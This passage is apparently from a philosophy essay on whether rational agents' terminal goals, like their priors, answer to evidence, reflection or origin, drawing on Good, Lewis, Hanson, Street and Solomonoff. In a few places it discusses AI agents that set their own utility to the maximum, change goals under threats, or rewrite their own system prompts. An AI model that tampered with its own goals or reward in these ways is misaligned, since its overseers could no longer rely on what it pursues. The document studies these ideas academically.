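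Health might disappoint her too. If she recovers, finds that she is no happier, and starts to care less about health, she had wanted it at least partly as a means to happiness, and we can ask the same question about happiness. The formula always allows this answer, because each world *w* already includes everything she cares about, so nothing more she could learn about *w* would matter to her. To that extent, terminal goals are immune to evidence by definition. Even a goal that seems to depend on a discovery can fit the formula. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) mentions an agent that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. A proof would change what the agent does, but its utility function covered both cases from the start.

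### Free evidence and changed goals

Before the trial, the patient thought the drug was equally likely to raise her chance of recovery to 90% or leave it at 30%. The table shows how good her options looked given her beliefs and utilities at that time.

| | If the drug works | If it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the drug now | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| Refuse it now | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| See the trial, then choose | 80 | 30 | 55 |
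| Stop caring about health, see the trial, then choose | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Waiting for the trial is better than deciding now because someone who waits can pick the best act in each column, instead of one act for both. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of a decision, and raises it if there is any chance that the evidence will change the decision. Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that Ramsey had sketched a version of this theorem in an unpublished note in the 1920s.

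The theorem holds only if the evidence is free and gathering it doesn't affect what happens. Skyrms illustrates the second condition with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and is sure it's dry because he lit it a little while ago. The person must also be certain that they will conditionalize on the evidence and then choose the best act. Skyrms imagines a captor who is about to put a worm in a prisoner's brain that will make the prisoner update on the opposite of whatever he observes. If the patient expected this to happen to her, she would expect to take the drug only if it didn't work, and the trial would be worth 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 20 = 25 to her.

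Good also assumed Savage's decision theory. The theorem fails in Jeffrey's theory, which values an act partly as a sign of how things already are. In Newcomb's problem, a person can take an opaque box alone or together with a box that contains $1,000. A psychologist has put a million dollars in the opaque box only if she predicted that the person would take it alone. A follower of Jeffrey's theory takes the opaque box alone, because doing so is good evidence that the million is there. But he would refuse a free look inside, because he would then take both boxes whatever he saw, and taking both is evidence that the psychologist left the opaque one empty. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* also uses a Newcomb case against the standard proof, and expresses doubt that Skyrms's repair works. Bradley and Steele (2015), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, show that the theorem also fails for people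 with imprecise credences, given the plausible decision theories now available for them.

But the theorem holds for anyone who meets its conditions, whatever their prior. A counterinductivist has as much reason, by their own standards, to look at free evidence as anyone else.

The last row of the table is different. Suppose a hypnotist could make the patient stop caring about health. She would then refuse the drug to avoid the nausea, even if the trial showed that it worked. She wouldn't regret this afterwards, but she has to use her present utilities to decide whether to see the hypnotist, and by those utilities the visit would leave her worse off. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) proved a general version of this for agents that can rewrite themselves. An agent has no incentive to change its goals if it foresees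 how the change would affect its later behaviour and evaluates the future by its present utility function. As an example of what can go wrong without the second condition, they describe a chess-playing agent that finds a command for setting its own utility permanently at the maximum, after which it has no reason to play good chess. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists a further condition, that the present utility function must not itself favour a change.

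Sometimes an agent's old goal is a reason to give that goal up. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines a machine that cares only about the number of paperclips and meets a more powerful one that cares about ecosystems. The powerful machine offers to build and maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the other adopts its goal, and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds if the other refuses. The weaker machine changes its goal because it calculates that doing so will lead to more paperclips. Miller and colleagues point out that an agent can also gain by visibly making itself care about keeping promises, because others will then trust it.

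The contrast between beliefs and goals is easy to overstate, because the patient would also expect to do worse if the worm reversed her learning or if someone replaced her credences at random. But people can ordinarily welcome learning from evidence in advance, whatever beliefs they start with. Anything that played the same role for terminal goals would have to give people with very different goals a reason to welcome it in advance too.

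### Uncertainty about what is valuable

People might be uncertain about what is valuable the way they are uncertain about a coin. Suppose Ann doesn't know whether friendship is valuable in itself or only for the pleasure it brings. She can have a real friend or an impostor who would be slightly better company and whose deception she would never discover. If friendship is valuable in itself, the real friend is worth 10 and the impostor 2. If only pleasure counts, the real friend is worth 5 and the impostor 6. When Ann averages these values, weighted by her credences, the real friend scores higher as long as her credence that friendship is valuable in itself is above 1/9. Evidence that lowered it below 1/9 would reverse her choice, even if she had never been wrong about what either companion would be like.

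If Ann's aim is to get whatever is valuable, Good's theorem gives her a reason to welcome this evidence. One could object that her terminal goal then never changes. Häggström made this objection when the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why a very intelligent machine couldn't see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal than making paperclips, and switch. He argued that a machine that switched for this reason had all along wanted to make paperclips only until it found something worthier by a more fundamental standard. He later conceded that his answer is a little circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable goal of simply making paperclips.

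The objection is partly about words, since Ann would change what she pursues for its own sake, whatever we call her deepest goal. It is less clear what could count as evidence for her. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, treat each possible world as a pair, made up of all the ordinary facts and all the facts about value. Suppose a person's credence in each pair is their credence in the ordinary facts multiplied by their credence in the facts about value. Then for any purely factual proposition F and any purely evaluative proposition V,

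P(V | F) = P(F) × P(V) / P(F) = P(V)

and no factual discovery will ever change this person's opinions about value. Many philosophers think that the ordinary facts determine what is valuable, which seems to rule out treating the two as independent. Bradley and List reply that people who don't know the correct theory of value can still think that the same facts might go with different values.

Ann's credences don't have to be independent in this way. Suppose a survey finds that most people who have thought hard about friendship would choose the real friend. Ann thinks this result had a probability of 0.8 if friendship is valuable in itself and 0.4 if it isn't, so her odds double. Ben thinks evolution would have given people the same preference either way, so he puts the probability at 0.8 in both cases and his odds stay the same.

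Hypotheses about a coin's bias supply their own likelihoods. If the chance of heads is 0.6, then the probability of heads on the next toss is 0.6, and anyone who denies this has misunderstood the hypothesis. The hypothesis that friendship is valuable in itself doesn't imply anything about surveys unless we add a premise about how people come to recognize value. Researchers who disagree about the reliability of a medical test can try it on patients whose condition they know by other means. Ann and Ben can't check their survey this way, because they can't repeat it in a world where they already know that friendship has no value of its own. Since they disagree about what survey results mean, more surveys won't lead them to agree.

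Some theories of value would make the survey direct evidence of what is valuable, such as the theory that being valuable just means being something people would want after careful reflection. But Ben may doubt this theory, and coherence doesn't determine how much credence he should give it. Uncertainty about value does allow evidence to change what people pursue, but how much it does so depends on a premise that coherence leaves as open as a prior.

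### Lewis on desire as belief

Ann wants things to the extent that she expects them to be valuable. David Lewis, who defended the Humean thesis that "we are moved entirely by desire", argued in *Desire as belief* (1988) and a sequel that rational people can't generally be like this. The simplest version of his argument measures desire on a scale from 0 to 1 and starts from the claim that a person's desire for a proposition A equals their credence that A is good:

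V(A) = P(A is good)

Lewis also assumed that learning A is true doesn't change how desirable A is, an assumption philosophers now call Invariance. Suppose someone wants the town to build a park. Under Invariance, their desire for the park stays the same when they learn that the town will build it. If this desire equals their credence that the park would be good, that credence must stay the same too. Their opinion about the park's goodness must therefore be independent of whether the town will build it.

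Conditionalization can remove this independence. Suppose someone has a credence of 1/2 that the town will build the park and, independently, 1/2 that the park would be good, so each of the four combinations has a credence of 1/4. A reliable friend then tells them that at least one of these propositions is true. This rules out one combination and raises the other three to 1/3 each. Their credence that the park would be good is now 2/3, but it would fall to 1/2 if they learned that the town will build it. So, except in trivial cases, nobody can always equate desire with belief, satisfy Invariance and conditionalize. Lewis concluded that desire is not belief.

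*Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2016) rejects Invariance instead. Lewis was using Jeffrey's theory, in which the desirability of a proposition is usually understood as how welcome the news of it would be. People who are almost certain they will survive the day won't be excited to hear that they will. Once they are certain of it, it isn't news, and it is only as desirable as a tautology, which nobody can welcome or regret.

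Bradley and Stefánsson still think the equation is wrong, because it allows for only two levels of goodness. Suppose two friends have fallen overboard. We are almost certain that it would be good to save either, and saving both seems about twice as desirable as saving one. If desire equals belief, we need a credence of nearly 2 that saving both would be good. *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* suggests that opponents of Hume could escape Lewis's argument by adopting causal decision theory, which looks only at what an act would bring about. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that the example of the two friends is just as much of a problem for the simple causal version.

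In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) avoids the difficulty by equating a rational person's desire for something with its expected goodness, which can take any value. He thinks Hume's followers and opponents should both accept this. They would still disagree about whether people's desires ultimately determine how good a world is, so Broome's proposal doesn't settle whether evidence can correct our most basic desires.

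Bradley and List's separation of facts from values also saves the equation from Lewis's argument. If the goodness of the park is purely evaluative, a person's opinion of it can remain independent of any factual discovery. But such a person would never change their basic desires because of anything they observed. Bradley and List also mention the option of giving up Invariance and letting facts and values be correlated. Evidence could then change basic desires, but only through the kind of premise that Ann and Ben disagree about.

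Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, find a different gap in Lewis's proof. Lewis assumed that "the park would be good" expresses the same proposition whoever is thinking about it. If what counts as good depends partly on the thinker's state of mind, the proposition can change as their credences change, and the proof fails. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, thinks it fails anyway. If desire equals belief, he argues, a person's credence that A is good must equal their credence that something good happens given A, so learning A can't change their credence that A is good. He also stresses that the standard of goodness can vary between people.

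This variation matters more to the comparison with priors than whether Lewis's proof is sound. Müller and Cannon, whom Häggström was answering, give the example of the moral claim that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal. Häggström replies that this is false from the point of view of a machine that cares only about winning at Go, because for that machine "better" means better for winning. Two people could have the same priors and the same evidence, want exactly what they believe to be good, and still want different things. So even if desires are a kind of belief, shared evidence may not make people's desires converge.

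### Full information and vivid reflection

Facts might also change desires without showing that any belief about value is false. In 1979 the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant information to mind. Someone who grew up poor might lose a craving for money, for example, after dwelling on how secure they have become.

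In a related account, Peter Railton held that a person's good consists in what a fully informed version of that person would want them to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and homesick and wants a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids instead.

This seems right about Lonnie, but he resembles the patient in the drug trial, because he wanted to feel better and was wrong about how. Full information would do for terminal goals what evidence does for priors only if it changed aims that don't rest on any mistake, and changed them in similar ways for different people. Railton didn't claim this much. He thought that what an informed self would want depends on the person's constitution and circumstances, so people who differ in these ways may have different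 goods.

Brandt's proposal covers more cases, because vivid reflection can change a desire that doesn't depend on a false belief. But it can also change desires that seem to have nothing wrong with them. A guest at a dinner party who vividly imagines the digestion going on around the table may lose his wish to eat with friends. He has learned nothing new, and it would be odd to say that he has discovered a fault in his earlier wish. A defender of Brandt's test might answer that he should also imagine the conversation, but the facts don't determine how much time he should spend imagining each.

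The order of the information may also matter. David Sobel pointed out that nobody who remembers other ways of life can know from the inside what it is like to live as an Amish person who has never heard of them. An adviser who tried out lives one at a time would need to forget some before experiencing others, and might prefer different lives depending on which came first. Order doesn't affect conditionalization, because multiplying the odds by the same likelihood ratios in any order gives the same result.

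### Whether fully rational agents would want the same things

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that having a reason to do something means that a fully rational version of you would want you to do it. That person would have no false beliefs, know everything relevant and deliberate correctly, which includes looking for a more unified set of desires. Smith thought that people who argue about what there is reason to do mean reasons for everyone, not just for themselves, and assume that fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given situation. He admitted that this assumption might be false, in which case there would be no such reasons. But he was encouraged by cases like slavery, where argument has helped to produce wide agreement, and thought that poor reasoning explained much of the remaining disagreement.

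Geoffrey Sayre-McCord doubted that information and correct deliberation would make people with very different desires converge. Sharon Street goes further in discussing Allan Gibbard's imagined Caligula, who is perfectly coherent and well informed and whose only aim is to make other people suffer. She accepts that nothing in his outlook would give him a reason to change.

Agreement about slavery is weaker evidence than Smith needs. The people who came to agree were all human, and many already cared about fairness or the suffering of others. Their agreement may show what people with these concerns will accept when they think clearly, but not what Caligula would accept. On the other hand, coherence doesn't show that Caligula is rational in every respect, any more than it shows this about the counterinductivist. Street needs a reason to think that no norm beyond coherence applies to Caligula,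 and Smith needs to say what such a norm is.

Häggström, who credits the idea to Stuart Armstrong, pictures an agent's goal as a point that moves through a space of possible goals as the agent reflects. If almost any point can be a resting place, the orthogonality thesis is roughly right. There might instead be a single resting place, which every agent would reach whatever its original goal. Häggström thinks this would require three disputed claims to be true: that there is an objectively correct morality, that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover it, and that any such agent that did so would act on it. Or there might be a limited number of resting places, with an agent's original goal determining which one it reached, or goals might never settle.

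The picture shows that we can reject Smith's claim without accepting that every goal is stable. If there were a few resting places, reflection would remove some of the arbitrariness of goals and leave the rest, much as evidence does with priors when people agree about some likelihoods and not others. But nobody knows how many resting places there are. The number may depend on what we count as reflection, since Brandt's vivid imagining might lead somewhere different from Smith's search for unity.

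### Causes and reasons

Agents' goals could also converge because of something other than reflection. Miller and colleagues suggest that intense competition might drive very capable artificial agents towards nearly the same utility function, one suited to winning favourable treatment from others. A paperclip maximizer in this position would give up nearly all its interest in paperclips. Each change could be a good move by the agent's standards at the time, but the similarity of the survivors' goals wouldn't show that those goals were worth having.

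In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six language models from 2024 and 2025 repeatedly rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that shape their answers. The number of revisions depended mostly on the model. Two Claude models chose to stop in every run, while GPT-4o chose to stop in only 11% of its runs. Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in the prompts of all six models, and in one run they persisted through more than a hundred revisions. However, Stroganov measured the content of the prompts, not the models' behavior. Companies also train their models in broadly similar ways, which could explain the agreement even if no model found a good reason for it.

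Beliefs too can change through causes that aren't reasons, as when a blow to the head makes someone certain that it is Tuesday. But we can compare a change in belief with the one that the person's prior and evidence support, and this change fails that test. Terminal goals have no agreed test of this kind. Suppose a man who was bored by music comes to love opera for its own sake after years of going with his wife. Perhaps he has learned to hear something valuable that was there all along, or perhaps the evenings simply changed him. His earlier self would have seen no point in the change and his later self is glad of it, so neither view settles which happened.

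Nobody has proved a general convergence theorem for terminal goals like the merging theorems for predictions. A limited one would be easy to state. Suppose that people want whatever is valuable, mean the same thing by "valuable", agree about how probable the evidence is under each view of value, and all give the true view some credence. If the evidence keeps distinguishing the true view from its rivals, the usual mathematics shows that their desires will converge. Street could accept this theorem and deny that Caligula meets its conditions, just as the counterinductivist doesn't meet the conditions of Blackwell and Dubins's theorem.

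Without a general theorem, nobody can guarantee that two people with different terminal goals will come to share the same ones, however long they reflect. Reasoning may still bear on goals, since an argument might give one person a good reason to abandon a goal even if it would leave Caligula unmoved. To rule that out, we would need something like Hume's claim that passions represent nothing and so can't be mistaken.

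## Whether it matters where a prior or a goal came from

Many priors and goals survive the tests of coherence and evidence, but if people have them because of a random draw of genes, that might seem a reason to give them up. Economists have argued about this for priors much more than for goals. In most of their models, people may want anything at all, but everyone starts with the same prior. In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (1995) asked why economists had accepted only utilities as personal, when Savage's theorem derives both utilities and probabilities separately for each person.

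### The common prior assumption

Under the common prior assumption, people's beliefs differ only because their information differs. If Ann thinks a share price will rise and Ben thinks it will fall, at least one of them knows something that the other doesn't. The assumption matters because it makes open disagreement hard to explain. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the posteriors, both know that both know them, and so on. (Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, shows that the proof also needs other strong assumptions, for example that it is common knowledge which prior the two people share.)

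*Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* (Hédoin 2016) reviews the reasons economists have given for assuming that people share a common prior. One practical reason is that an economist who could choose priors freely could explain any behaviour, for example by giving a pessimistic prior to a family that buys overpriced insurance. But economists already accept explanations that instead give the family an unusual dislike of risk. As Hédoin says, letting preferences vary is no less ad hoc than letting probabilities vary, so this reason doesn't answer Morris.

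The game theorist John Harsanyi thought that rational people with the same information would have no reason to disagree. Hédoin points out that Harsanyi made almost the same argument about preferences, that people who didn't know which person they were would agree about those too. This would constrain goals as well as priors, and so remove the asymmetry that puzzled Morris. But the argument applies only to people who don't know who they are, and it isn't obvious why their agreement should bind anyone who does.

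In 1998 the economist Faruk Gul raised a more basic problem, in a comment reprinted as *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (2023). If the prior describes what people believed at some earlier time, Bayesian theory doesn't require those beliefs to be the same. If there was no earlier time, the prior only records what people believe now about the world and about each other's beliefs, and it is unclear what sharing a prior would mean. Aumann replied that the earlier stage can be hypothetical. He proved that people have a common prior if they update by Bayes' rule and always have the same credences when they have the same information. Hédoin objects that the second condition is already the assumption Aumann was defending, which seems right.

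*Superconditioning* (Huttegger 2024) gives a better answer to Gul's worry about meaning by showing how to tell from people's possible posteriors whether they could have come from a common prior, even if nobody ever held that prior. Suppose Ann's credence in rain will be 0.6 or 0.8, depending on what she learns, and Ben's will be 0.3 or 0.5. A prior must be a weighted average of the posteriors it might lead to, so Ann's is between 0.6 and 0.8, Ben's is between 0.3 and 0.5, and they can't be the same. Both are also sure to like a bet in which Ann pays Ben $55 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains, because each expects to gain at least $5 whatever they learn. If Ben's possible credences were 0.3 and 0.7, both could have started at 0.65, and no bet on rain would be sure to attract both of them. Huttegger credits the game theorist Dov Samet with the general result that people have a common prior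 if and only if there is no such bet.

The common prior assumption is therefore meaningful without an earlier stage, but Ann and Ben still need a reason to satisfy it. A bookmaker could make $6 by buying the ticket from Ben for $52 and selling it to Ann for $58, much as Christensen's bookmaker profited from a married couple, but neither Ann nor Ben would be incoherent.

### Hanson's argument from origins

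Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, bases an argument on how people acquired their priors. In *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, he introduces the argument with a person who learns that, a few minutes earlier, someone put a probe into their brain and randomly changed their prior. The person would probably want to reverse the change. If so, some origins count against a prior, and we can ask whether ordinary genetic inheritance is one of them.

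To state this formally, Hanson needs people to be uncertain about which priors they will have. Standard models don't allow that, because in them everyone always knows everyone's prior. He therefore imagines a "pre-agent" for each person, who doesn't yet know which priors nature will hand out. The pre-agent has a pre-prior, *q*ᵢ, which gives a probability to every combination of a state of the world and an assignment of priors to people. If **p** is an assignment that gives person *i* the prior *p*ᵢ, Hanson's condition for any event E is

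*q*ᵢ(E | **p**) = *p*ᵢ(E)

The left side is the probability the pre-agent would give E after learning who got which prior, and the right side is the person's own prior probability of E. Hanson calls this condition pre-rationality. It requires people to have the prior that their pre-agent would reach by treating the assignment of priors as evidence. Different people may have different pre-priors.

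Only person *i*'s own prior appears on the right side, so if the other people's priors had been different and *i*'s had been the same, neither side would have changed. Once the pre-agent knows *i*'s prior, it must therefore treat everyone else's priors as irrelevant to E. But if *i*'s own prior had given E a higher probability, the pre-agent would have to think E more likely.

Suppose Ann and Ben are siblings, and each was equally likely to inherit an optimistic gene from their mother or a pessimistic one from their father, independently of the other. (Hanson uses optimism as an example, and notes that researchers disagree about whether genes influence it.) Optimists start with a credence of 0.7 that next year's harvest will be good, and pessimists with 0.3. The table shows what pre-rationality requires of their pre-priors.

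| Ann's gene | Ben's gene | Probability of a good harvest in Ann's pre-prior | Probability of a good harvest in Ben's pre-prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Optimistic | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Optimistic | Pessimistic | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Pessimistic | Optimistic | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Pessimistic | Pessimistic | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Each row has a probability of 1/4, so Ann's pre-prior gives a good harvest a probability of 0.5 overall. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she got the optimistic gene is 0.5 × 0.7 / 0.5 = 0.7 if the harvest will be good and 0.3 if it will be bad. The probability that Ben got it is 0.5 in both cases. To be pre-rational, then, Ann must think that the gene she received at conception was a sign of next year's harvest and that her brother's wasn't, while Ben must think the reverse.

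Under Mendel's rules of inheritance, both genes are random draws that have nothing to do with harvests. A pre-agent who accepted these rules would assign the same probability in all four rows, and pre-rationality would then require the optimist and the pessimist to assign that probability too. Hanson concludes that people who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same prior. For example, two astronomers with the same data who disagree about whether the universe is finite can't attribute their disagreement to priors they inherited by chance. Each would have to think that his own prior was fitted to the size of the universe and that his colleague's was not.

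Hanson allows that some origins could be legitimate. Humans might have evolved to be more pessimistic if they had lived in harsher environments, so the average attitude of the species might carry some information about harvests, but that wouldn't justify differences in attitude between siblings. He thinks priors that children pick up by copying adults face the same problem as genes. Some children may be better at extracting information from what they see, but then they differ from other children in their information and not in their priors.

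### Whether Ann has to care

Ann was never a pre-agent. She also learned about Mendel at school, long after she acquired her prior, while her pre-agent would know no genetics. Hanson addresses this difference in knowledge by adding background information to both sides of the condition, so that the pre-agent can know what Ann knows about inheritance. But Ann, not the pre-agent, still has to decide what to believe. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, examines this difficulty in *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*. A real agent has no pre-prior, so it is hard to see why a rule about pre-priors should influence what it believes. Yet Demski also finds Hanson's intuitions convincing, and observes that the people persuaded by the argument have no pre-priors either.

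Accuracy helps show what the two sides disagree about. If a fair draw will set someone's credence in a good harvest at 0.7 or 0.3, their expected squared error is 0.04 greater than if they adopted 0.5, however often harvests are good. (The 0.04 is the square of 0.2, the distance from 0.5 to either number.) A participant in the discussion of Demski's essay made the same point about averaging in general. So before the draw, anyone who wanted to be accurate would prefer to adopt 0.5. After the draw, Ann has a credence of 0.7. Judging by that credence, she can expect a squared error of 0.21, compared with 0.25 if she moved to 0.5, so she can say that she was lucky.

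Ann's answer is coherent, but Ben can give the same answer, and neither has any evidence of being the lucky one apart from the prior in dispute. Ann accepts that her 0.7 came from a draw unrelated to harvests, and she would distrust a thermometer whose readings were unrelated to the temperature. This seems a good reason for her to revise her prior, though keeping it would not break any rule of probability.

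Wei Dai had put a similar case to Hanson. A programmer tosses a coin to decide whether a robot will start with a credence of 0.6 or 0.4 that a later toss will land heads. To be pre-rational, the robot would have to think that the two tosses were correlated, which it has no reason to believe. Dai complained that Hanson didn't explain how such a robot could become pre-rational. Hanson answered that how to become rational from any starting point is too hard to solve all at once, and that he had only proposed one more constraint. Demski thinks something is wrong with the robot even though it breaks no law of probability, but doesn't know what rule would fix it.

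Some robots could correct themselves without a pre-prior. In Demski's example, cosmic rays occasionally rewrite a robot's beliefs. Its designers can't fully protect it, but they can give it a prior that treats signs of a hit as evidence that the affected beliefs are unreliable. If it isn't too badly damaged, it will repair itself by ordinary conditionalization. However, a robot with a different prior could coherently treat the same signs as irrelevant. Whether an agent responds to the origin of its beliefs therefore depends partly on its prior, which Hanson hoped to constrain.

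Yudkowsky would resist giving up a prior solely because of where it came from. According to the discussion of Demski's essay, Yudkowsky holds that justification has to stop somewhere, so we can't require every belief to come from an endless chain of unbiased steps. If any bias in a prior's history disqualified it, nobody would have a prior left to judge anything with, including that history.

That is a good reply to someone who demands that a prior have a perfect origin. It helps Ann less, because the objection to her 0.7 comes from her own beliefs about genes and harvests, and she can use those beliefs to correct the prior. A counterinductivist may be unable to do the same. Suppose he learns that people with his unusual gene have forecast badly in every generation so far. By his reasoning, this is evidence that they are about to start forecasting well. So a prior's origin can undermine it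 only for people whose other beliefs connect a bad origin with a bad forecast.

### An implanted belief and an implanted desire

Hanson borrows another example from the philosopher William Talbott. A man is strongly convinced that fleas sing, then learns that experimenters gave him this conviction by adjusting his brain. They would have done this whether or not fleas sing, so he was equally likely to end up convinced either way, and his strong feeling of being right is no evidence about fleas. Unless he has other evidence, he should go back to thinking that fleas probably don't sing.

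Suppose the experimenters had instead given him a desire to collect fleas for its own sake. They would have done this whatever fleas were like, but the desire wasn't a forecast about fleas, so there may be no event it should have been correlated with but wasn't. When he learns how he got the desire, he can check his beliefs about fleas, collecting and himself and find none of them false. If he then considers having the desire removed, he has to decide based on what he wants now, which includes a large flea collection, just as the patient who considered visiting the hypnotist had to decide based on his current desires.

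He might still want to be rid of his desire to collect fleas. Most people dislike being manipulated, and he may wish his ambitions had grown out of his earlier life. If this wish is stronger than the desire, he has a good reason to go back to the laboratory. But this is a conflict between two of his goals, and someone who didn't mind the manipulation could learn the same facts and go on collecting. Not minding the experiment wouldn't justify the other man's conviction about fleas, because it wouldn't make fleas any more likely to sing.

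We can apply Hanson's argument to goals using the same siblings. Suppose that one gene makes people love the sea for its own sake and another makes them love the mountains, and that Ann draws the first and Ben the second. In the earlier table, Ann had to believe that her gene was more likely if the harvest was going to be good. A similar table for goals would need some event that makes loving the sea appropriate, and there may not be one. Ann can accept that she would have loved the mountains if she had drawn the other gene, and that Ben's gene is no worse than hers, without this giving her a reason to love the sea less.

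Demski similarly thinks that if two people discover that only genetic chance separates them, it seems reasonable for them to average their beliefs but not their values. This may be because, as in the harvest calculation, the average of 0.7 and 0.3 has a smaller expected error than a random choice between them when both are estimates of the same frequency. Loving the sea and loving the mountains aren't estimates of the same thing, so averaging them doesn't reduce an error. Ann and Ben might agree to spend their holiday at a lake, but they would do so because each wants the other's company or a holiday that partly suits them, not because each has found a mistake in what they love.

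Dai thought that if the argument worked for probabilities, it would also work for utilities, and Hanson disagreed. Hanson's position depends on his distinction between an unlikely event and an unimportant one. If Ann's prior only measured how much she cares about different worlds, she could say that the optimistic gene had made her care more about worlds with good harvests. This would be a fact about her, like her love of the sea, and she wouldn't take it as evidence about the weather. Demski finds the boundary between beliefs and preferences somewhat fuzzy. Where it is unclear whether an attitude is a belief or a preference, it is also unclear how much its genetic origin can discredit it.

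### Street's Darwinian dilemma

All this changes if facts about value can make goals correct or mistaken. Suppose one gene makes people value knowledge for its own sake and another makes them value only comfort. Ann, who got the first, believes that knowledge is valuable in itself, whatever anyone wants. She can now ask whether she was more likely to get her gene if knowledge is valuable. She wasn't, because under Mendel's rules her chance of getting it was the same either way. Her love of knowledge is therefore no evidence that knowledge is valuable, and she has the same problem as she had with the harvest.

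The siblings' goals differ, but most human goals don't differ much, and Hanson's argument doesn't challenge the ones that the whole species shares. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) questions those shared goals too. She argues against realism, which she defines as the view that at least some evaluative facts hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes. She starts from the claim that evolution has had an enormous influence on what people value. For example, parents who cared about their children left more descendants than parents who didn't, which helps to explain why nearly everyone thinks that children's welfare matters.

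Realists then have to say how this influence relates to the independent facts. If they say there is no relation, then evolution could have led people to value the right things only by a remarkable coincidence. Street compares it to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides decide the boat's course. If they say instead that evolution led our ancestors towards the truth about value, they are offering a scientific hypothesis, and Street thinks it is a poor one. People who cared for their children would have left more descendants whether or not children's welfare mattered independently, so the facts about value add nothing to the explanation. By contrast, believing that a tiger was nearby helped our ancestors to survive because there often was a tiger.

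Someone who thinks that value depends on people's attitudes can avoid the dilemma. If children's welfare matters because people care about it, or would after reflection, the evolutionary origin of that concern doesn't count against it. Street regards this as a reason to give up realism. So the origin of a goal threatens it most for people who think their goals could be mistaken, who are also the people for whom goals are most like beliefs.

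Realists have several replies. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the hypothesis that moral attitudes track moral facts all fail. *Reason monolithism* (2023) allows that the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of realism escapes Street's dilemma because it doesn't need such tracking, but argues that it faces a different version of the same problem. A realist could also borrow Yudkowsky's point that we have to judge evolution's influence with the values we have. Children's welfare matters, the realist could say, so evolution evidently led us to something true. People check their eyesight in a similar way, by looking at things, but eyesight can fail the test, as when a stick that looks bent in water turns out to be straight to the touch. Caligula's goal, by contrast, would pass if he reasoned in the same way about the value of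 suffering.

*Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a handout for a Harvard philosophy course, describes another common reply, that if Street's argument refutes realism about reasons for action, it must also refute realism about reasons for belief. Evolution presumably influenced people's sense of what counts as good evidence as well as their sense of what is worth doing. Many philosophers find it absurd that what we have reason to believe should depend on our attitudes, so they conclude that the argument must be faulty somewhere.

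If these philosophers are right that there are independent facts about both kinds of reason or about neither, the norm against counterinduction is no safer from Street's argument than a norm against Caligula's goal. But Ann's credence about the harvest would still differ from her love of knowledge, because the harvest will be good or bad, and her credence more or less accurate, even if no independent fact determines what she has reason to believe. Her love of knowledge can be correct or incorrect in a comparable way only if realism about value is true.

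## Simplicity as a constraint on priors

A counterinductivist can be coherent and keep his view of the world whatever evidence he sees and whatever he learns about his genes. Critics can still object that this view is needlessly complicated. Scientists often prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, a principle called Occam's razor. If rationality required everyone to share this preference, it would exclude many priors that coherence permits. But anyone who defends this requirement has to explain what simplicity is and why simple theories should be more likely to be true.

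### Solomonoff's prior

The American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed an exact definition of simplicity. According to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, he wanted a completely general theory of inductive reasoning that would overcome the shortcomings of Carnap's. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), he based the prior of a sequence of symbols on the lengths of the programs that make a universal machine print it.

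Suppose we write everything an observer might see as a string of zeros and ones, and write a program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The chance of getting a particular program of L bits is 2^(−L), and this is the program's weight. The prior of a string x is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−L(p))

A string therefore has a higher prior if a shorter program prints it, or if more programs do. The sum leaves out any program that merely adds bits to another program on the list, so the total never exceeds 1. Some programs stop printing, which makes the weights add up to less than they should. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, notes that the raw weights therefore break the axioms of probability, but rescaling them fixes this.

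Suppose the shortest program for a law under which the sun rises every day is 100 bits long. Another law is the same except that the sun doesn't rise on 1 June 2040. Its program has to specify the date, which takes another 30 bits. The prior odds between the two laws are 2^(−100) / 2^(−130) = 2^30, or about a billion to one in favour of the law without the exception. Both laws predict the same sunrises until that day, so conditionalizing on those sunrises doesn't change the odds.

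Thirty bits can pick out any of 2^30 days, which is nearly three million years' worth, and the laws with an exception on one of those days together have as much prior weight as the law with none. If these were the only hypotheses, someone with this prior would start out only 50% confident that the sun will always rise, but their credence that it will fail to rise on any given day would be about one in two billion. Laplace's rule, by contrast, assigns zero probability to a law that covers an endless series.

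### What coherence already requires

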